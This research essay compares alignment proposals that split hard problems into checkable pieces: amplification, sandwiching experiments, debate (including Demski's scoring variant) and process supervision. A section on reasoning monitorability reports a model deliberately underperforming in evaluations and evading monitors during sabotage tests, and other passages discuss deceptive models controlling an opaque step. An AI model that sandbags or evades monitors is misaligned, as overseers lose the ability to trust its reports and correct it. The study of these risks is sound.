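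METR's horizon is set at a 50% success rate, and METR can tell the successes from the failures because it chose tasks it can score. A tree that needed ten steps of that length to succeed, each with an independent 50% chance, would finish correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. Voting would not reliably help, since it works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. Steps well below the model's horizon are safer, so a longer horizon justifies larger steps, but not the largest possible.

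As Stuhlmüller noted, these models also reached their horizons by learning from outcomes rather than from a human-supervised tree. That undermines any expectation that reaching this level of ability would require amplification. It doesn't show that amplification would fail, or that models trained on outcomes can be trusted with questions whose answers nobody can score.

### Does sandwiching test decomposition?

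In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to practise supervising models that know more than their supervisors. The model is more capable than the non-experts who use it but less capable than the experts who check the result. The non-experts represent the position everyone would be in if no human expert could check the work.

In 2022, Sam Bowman and colleagues had participants answer specialised exam questions, and questions about stories they didn't have time to read in full, with the help of a chatbot that was often wrong. Participants did substantially better than the chatbot alone and better than they did without it, but worse than experts. Bowman and colleagues described ordinary chat as a trivial baseline and hoped other researchers would test better methods against it.

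Akbir Khan and colleagues tested a similar setup with debate in 2024. Two models that could read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, in front of a judge who could not read the story. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

Bowman's result fits Wentworth's prediction, but one reader objected that sandwiching can score any method of oversight, and that is the better argument about what the experiment tests. Bowman's participants could see the whole question and conversation, so nobody had to work on a piece without knowing what it was for.

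Bowman's result is still relevant to amplification, which stalls unless a person working with the model does better than the model alone. Bowman's participants met that condition for one round. If a new model learned to imitate them, someone would still have to show that a person working with the new model outperforms that model alone, and that the improvement continues on questions too large for one person to follow.

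OpenAI's book summaries are closer to a sandwiching test of decomposition, because people who had not read the books supervised the steps and people who had read them gave the final ratings. But no other group supervised the same model without splitting the task. A proper comparison would give two groups of equally qualified non-experts the same model and the same amount of time, but let one group follow the whole problem and show the other only separate steps.

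### Which readings gain support

The book summaries and the Minecraft results favour reading one for tasks whose parts depend heavily on each other. In the novels, a detail's importance may only become clear several chapters later, so the person or rule dividing the text can't know what to keep together. The equal-budget comparisons also support reading one, but only against the strong form. They show that splitting often reduces performance on tasks a single model can handle, but it could still help on tasks that no single model can.

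The results from the Towers of Hanoi and from the work on counting and comparing lines support reading two. Tiredness, unnoticed slips and time spent catching up hindered Ought's participants, and models with good software can largely avoid these problems on suitable tasks. The results on mathematical problems in *Recursive Language Models* fit both readings. Splitting worked when the model was given hints, as expected under reading two, but even a very capable model couldn't reliably find the splits without them. For a new problem, nobody can supply the hints in advance.

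Models allow cleaner tests than people do, as reading four claims. Researchers can now compare the same worker with and without delegation, at a known cost, which Ought never managed. Because models' time horizons are growing rapidly, old results about weak workers may also have little bearing on current ones. These are reasons to measure again with models, but so far the new measurements clearly support only the weak form of the hypothesis.

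Hardly any of this evidence bears on reading three. The workers in these trees were cooperative, and the most successful trees had steps that are easy to check. For example, anyone can see whether a move in the Towers of Hanoi is legal. An obfuscated argument can mislead because nobody knows which of its many plausible steps is false.

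## How much of the bet fails if some tasks cannot be split

Only some tasks split well. Wentworth thinks a single task that doesn't could make an alignment plan fail, while Ought thinks splitting is worth doing wherever it works. More experiments wouldn't settle this, because the two sides could agree about which tasks split well and still disagree about how many must do so for a plan to work.

### One stuck subproblem

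Wentworth's argument has three premises:

1. A plan that relies on splitting must solve alignment through a very large number of subproblems, since workers split each subproblem again.
2. People must be able to split every one of these without missing a crucial consideration.
3. A single subproblem that they can't split blocks the whole plan.

The large number matters because small failure rates add up. If people can split 99% of subproblems and failures are independent, a plan with 100 subproblems succeeds about 37% of the time, and a plan with 1,000 almost never succeeds. Elsewhere in the same discussion, though, Wentworth asked only that people be able to split the large majority of real problems, a much weaker requirement.

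People also have some choice about which subproblems to face. If there were ten independent routes to a solution, each with a 37% chance of working, at least one would work about 99% of the time. Wentworth's wording allows for this, since he asks whether alignment can be solved without running into an unsplittable subproblem. But the routes may not be independent. For example, every way of judging whether an action is safe might depend on knowing what the affected people want, and failing to work that out would make every route fail.

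Splitting a problem can also help people find a solution that doesn't itself split. To develop logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, Scott Garrabrant listed smaller properties he wanted, invented systems with one property each, then combined more and more of them until he had a system with every property. The finished method has no parts that correspond to those subproblems. This is a good argument for dividing up a research problem but a poor one for using isolated workers, because Garrabrant knew all the earlier attempts.

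At the end of his sequence on factored cognition, Rafael Harth gave a reason to expect some subproblems to be hard to split. He argued that working out what to ask next may be most of the work. Someone thinking alone alternates between asking and answering, and each answer suggests a better question. In his simple model, each question increases understanding by a fraction c, so t questions multiply it by (1 + c)^t. If c is 10%, 30 questions multiply it by about 17, and 300 multiply it by more than a trillion. A worker with an hour can't ask 300 questions in sequence, even if assistants answer each one perfectly.

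The worker could ask an assistant what to ask next, but would first have to write down everything learned so far. Harth was 85% confident that Ought would fail to solve the equivalent of a textbook's hardest exercise using people who each had 30 minutes and didn't know the material. His model is crude, as he acknowledged, but it explains why more assistants might not help where more time would.

### Sending it to a stronger worker

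When a worker gets stuck on a subproblem, a company would give it to someone more capable and tell them more about the project. Amplification does the first of these automatically, because the helpers improve with every round of training. One of Wentworth's readers argued that it doesn't matter if a decomposition tree fails on an important problem, as long as the next round does better.

Christiano defines an obstruction as a division of all possible agents into a lower and a higher group, such that no agent in the lower group can be amplified to match any agent in the higher one. A hard subproblem is not necessarily an obstruction, because the agents may improve at other things first and come back to it. But if there is an obstruction, further rounds only train agents to imitate a team that can't get past it. Wentworth's third premise holds in this case, but he hasn't shown that alignment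 contains an obstruction.

The stronger worker could also come from outside the tree, as a model trained end to end that sees the whole problem. This gets around an obstruction, but people then have to decide whether to trust an answer they couldn't have produced in pieces. They may still be able to check it in pieces, as in factored evaluation. A subproblem therefore threatens the plan most when people can't split the work of answering it or of checking the answer, and no test will reveal whether the answer was right.

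In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano's replies seemed to answer one objection at a time while making other difficulties worse. The same complaint applies to calling in a stronger worker, which makes the plan more capable but gives people less assurance about the work. Wentworth's argument is therefore strongest against a plan that promises people can vouch for every part of the work.

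### What nine clear steps are worth

Ought promises only that reducing end-to-end training helps "even on the margin". The more of a system people can read, the less they need interpretability research, which tries to infer what a neural network is computing from its internal activity.

A system might recommend flood defences for a town in ten steps. An engineer can check each of the first nine, which include tasks such as collecting river records, estimating costs and ruling out plans that would flood the neighbours. The tenth step, which determines the recommendation, is a model that nobody can interpret.

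The value of the nine steps depends on how much freedom the tenth has. Ought described an intermediate design in which an opaque model predicts long-term results, but only to choose between actions that already look about equally good to people. If the nine steps leave three acceptable plans, then at worst, the tenth picks the least good of them. But if the tenth step can recommend anything after reading the nine reports, the town gets a recommendation without an explanation, even though the reports are reliable.

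The risk also grows with the number of options. If 1% of the plans the engineers approve are disastrous, a list of three approved plans has about a 3% chance of including a disastrous one, and a list of 1,000 almost certainly includes one. A model choosing at random would still rarely pick one, but a model with the wrong aim might search for one.

Ought's argument is fairly strong against ordinary mistakes. If each opaque step goes wrong 20% of the time and each inspected step 1% of the time, ten opaque steps all go right about 11% of the time. Replacing nine of them with inspected steps raises this to 73%, and testers know that most of the remaining risk is in the one opaque step. This assumes that errors are independent, so it offers little reassurance about a model that misleads people deliberately, since such a model only needs to control the step that decides the outcome.

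The nine steps also need their own training signals. If training rewards all ten for the final result, the earlier steps can learn to shape their outputs to suit the tenth, for instance by leaving out a plan that the tenth would otherwise have to reject. People could read every step and still not notice the omission.

Ivan Vendrov, replying to Ought's post, doubted that developers would keep the steps separate, because he thought whoever maintained such a system would be under strong pressure to optimise all of it for results. He also thought that limited human supervision might be better used to specify the desired outcome. He thought separate components had a better chance of winning out through specialisation, as when someone builds a robot arm from a chain of components instead of training one network to turn camera images into movements.

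That is a serious problem for the marginal argument, because a small improvement in safety only helps while someone keeps paying for it. But specifying the outcome better won't help much with the flood defences if no flood will test them for decades, and Ought had this kind of case in mind. An opaque predictor in the tenth step would also have few real floods to learn from.

### When a model's account of its work becomes less reliable

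Even an inspectable step contains computation that nobody sees. Byrnes's *Thoughts on process based supervision* describes the method's appeal as he first understood it: the model prints what it is going to do and then does it, so people can read the printouts to see what is happening. This works only if the computation between printouts matches them.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) makes this harder to assume. It reports that the written reasoning of the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to write anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being caught, and it sometimes evaded OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks.

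Most of this evidence comes from tests in which people instructed Astra to hide. OpenAI found no sign of secret messages within ordinary text, and considered Astra better aligned than its predecessor overall. Some safety experts were more worried about the precedent. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026), they feared that other companies would copy and extend Astra's "looped" design until models' reasoning became completely opaque. (A looped model passes information through the same layers several times, so it can do more work before it writes anything.)

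If written reasoning becomes less informative, the boundaries between separate steps become more valuable. A worker who receives one paragraph from another can't use anything the paragraph leaves out, and a person can read the same paragraph. This is true no matter how opaque both workers are.

But needing such boundaries doesn't make a task splittable, and the Astra results contain no evidence about which tasks can be split. Boundaries also don't reveal a worker's intentions, so if a model deliberately does one step badly, its output may look like an honest mistake.

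Some forms of process supervision do not require dividing a task between isolated workers. In OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, one model wrote every step of a solution with the whole problem in view and received feedback on each step. This produced better results on a set of maths problems than feedback on final answers. The safety benefit of this approach, though, depends heavily on whether the written steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

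### Debate without factored cognition

If a powerful system searches for the option that people rate highest, it may find one that is terrible in a way they overlooked. A long list of approved flood plans is an example of this problem. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (2020), Abram Demski asked whether debate could prevent it even if factored cognition fails.

Demski's argument starts from Stuart Armstrong's hypothesis that whenever an option would violate a person's values, there is some way to explain to them why. Demski called such an explanation a defeater. Training a model to produce defeaters isn't enough, because it might learn to argue convincingly against anything. He therefore also assumed that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own, which explains what is wrong with it.

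In his version of debate, the judge scores each statement right after it is made. In his example, someone has found $100, and the first AI suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. If the judge finds this decisive, the second AI gains one point and the first loses two. The first can then answer that a friend would take the kitten, or it can concede and lose no more points.

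The unequal scores are meant to make conceding better than lying. A false reply that the opponent exposes with probability q earns 1 − 2q points on average, so it loses points once q exceeds one half. If a defeated player lost one point instead of two, the average would be 1 − q, and a false reply would never lose points on average.

Demski gave up much of what debate originally promised. Irving and colleagues' theorem covers questions whose full justification is far too long for anyone to read, but it requires the judge to accept claims about large computations until the other side challenges them. Demski was reluctant to ask this of a judge early in training, when the debaters may well be lying, so his judge assesses each claim on its merits. Debate with such a judge covers only problems in NP, roughly those whose answers are easy to check once found, such as finding a delivery route shorter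 than a given length.

In his account, the later rounds of debate correct the judge's mistakes instead of enabling the judge to decide harder questions. He imagined a judge who can easily add up the distances on a route but approves any route the AI calls "democratic". A second debater can point out that nobody checked the total.

Debate needs factored cognition only for its ambitious guarantees, which are that it approximates HCH and that it can settle questions with enormous justifications. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on debate between AI systems, Sam Bowman expressed a similar hope, that every answer people rely on would ultimately rest on something a human fully understood. Without factored cognition, debate might still give people a way to reject bad answers when someone can explain the flaw.

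Demski suggested that finished debate systems could help the judge in later rounds, which would extend the method to larger questions. But this is a form of amplification, and he acknowledged that it would need its own safety argument.

### Objections to Demski's version

Rohin Shah pointed out that the scoring rule can also give honest players a reason to concede. If the first player lies and the second expects a convincing false rebuttal more than half the time, the second does better by conceding. Demski agreed that this was really bad. Shah also argued that if every argument has a convincing reply, including the honest ones, no scoring rule can separate honest players from dishonest ones. Demski then relied on the hope that lies would be harder to find during training. He conceded that this would be difficult to establish, and that spelling it out had somewhat lowered his confidence in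 debate.

Shah first argued that Demski's assumption implies a form of factored cognition. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato had for lunch two days before he met Socrates. The question has a true answer, but no argument could establish it, however the question was split. Shah eventually accepted that the two assumptions were separate.

Other readers questioned whether the judge could recognise a good defeater. One pointed out that a simple description of the flaw isn't enough, because the judge must also see that it fits the argument. Another imagined someone with a popular-science knowledge of quantum mechanics who has a week to prepare for a mathematical exam. Two superintelligent tutors help, but one secretly wants the student to fail. The reader expected a poor mark, because a few well-chosen half-truths can ruin an understanding that takes a long time to build.

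Obfuscated arguments cause a different problem. Their flaw may be easy to explain once found, so they needn't contradict Demski's assumption that a defeater exists, but he also needs a debater who can find it. The ambitious version of debate had a similar problem, since Barnes and Christiano could promise little beyond problems in NP when debaters have limited time. At that point, Demski's modest goal was about as much as anyone could promise, although prover-estimator debate has since gone further for stable arguments.

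### What each plan needs

In the same discussion, Shah distinguished two requirements that the weak, middle and strong forms of the hypothesis leave open. Amplification requires people to find a good way to split the question, with whatever help the current model can give. In debate, the debaters can find the split, but a good one must exist and the judge must recognise that each part is sound.

Harth illustrated the difference with a proof in linear algebra, which he divided into seven claims. One of them is that λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾. A judge with school algebra can check this without knowing what λ stands for, though they could not have come up with the proof. Debate can therefore work on tasks that people can't split themselves, but amplification can do so only if the model supplies the split.

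The table combines this distinction with the three strengths.

| Plan | Who finds the split | Strength needed | If one essential task can't be split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | People, helped by the current model | Middle for alignment tasks, strong to match end-to-end systems | Progress stops if there is no way round the task |
| Debate as first proposed | The debaters, while the judge checks one path | Middle or strong, but people need only recognise a good split | The honest side may be unable to prove its answer |
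| Debate on Demski's assumptions | Nobody | None of the three, but debaters must find flaws and judges must recognise them | The judge can still reject answers with explainable flaws |
| Process supervision in place of end-to-end training | Developers or models | Middle for alignment tasks, strong to replace end-to-end training everywhere | An opaque step remains and may decide the result |
| Process supervision to reduce end-to-end training | Developers or models | Weak | People can still check the other steps |
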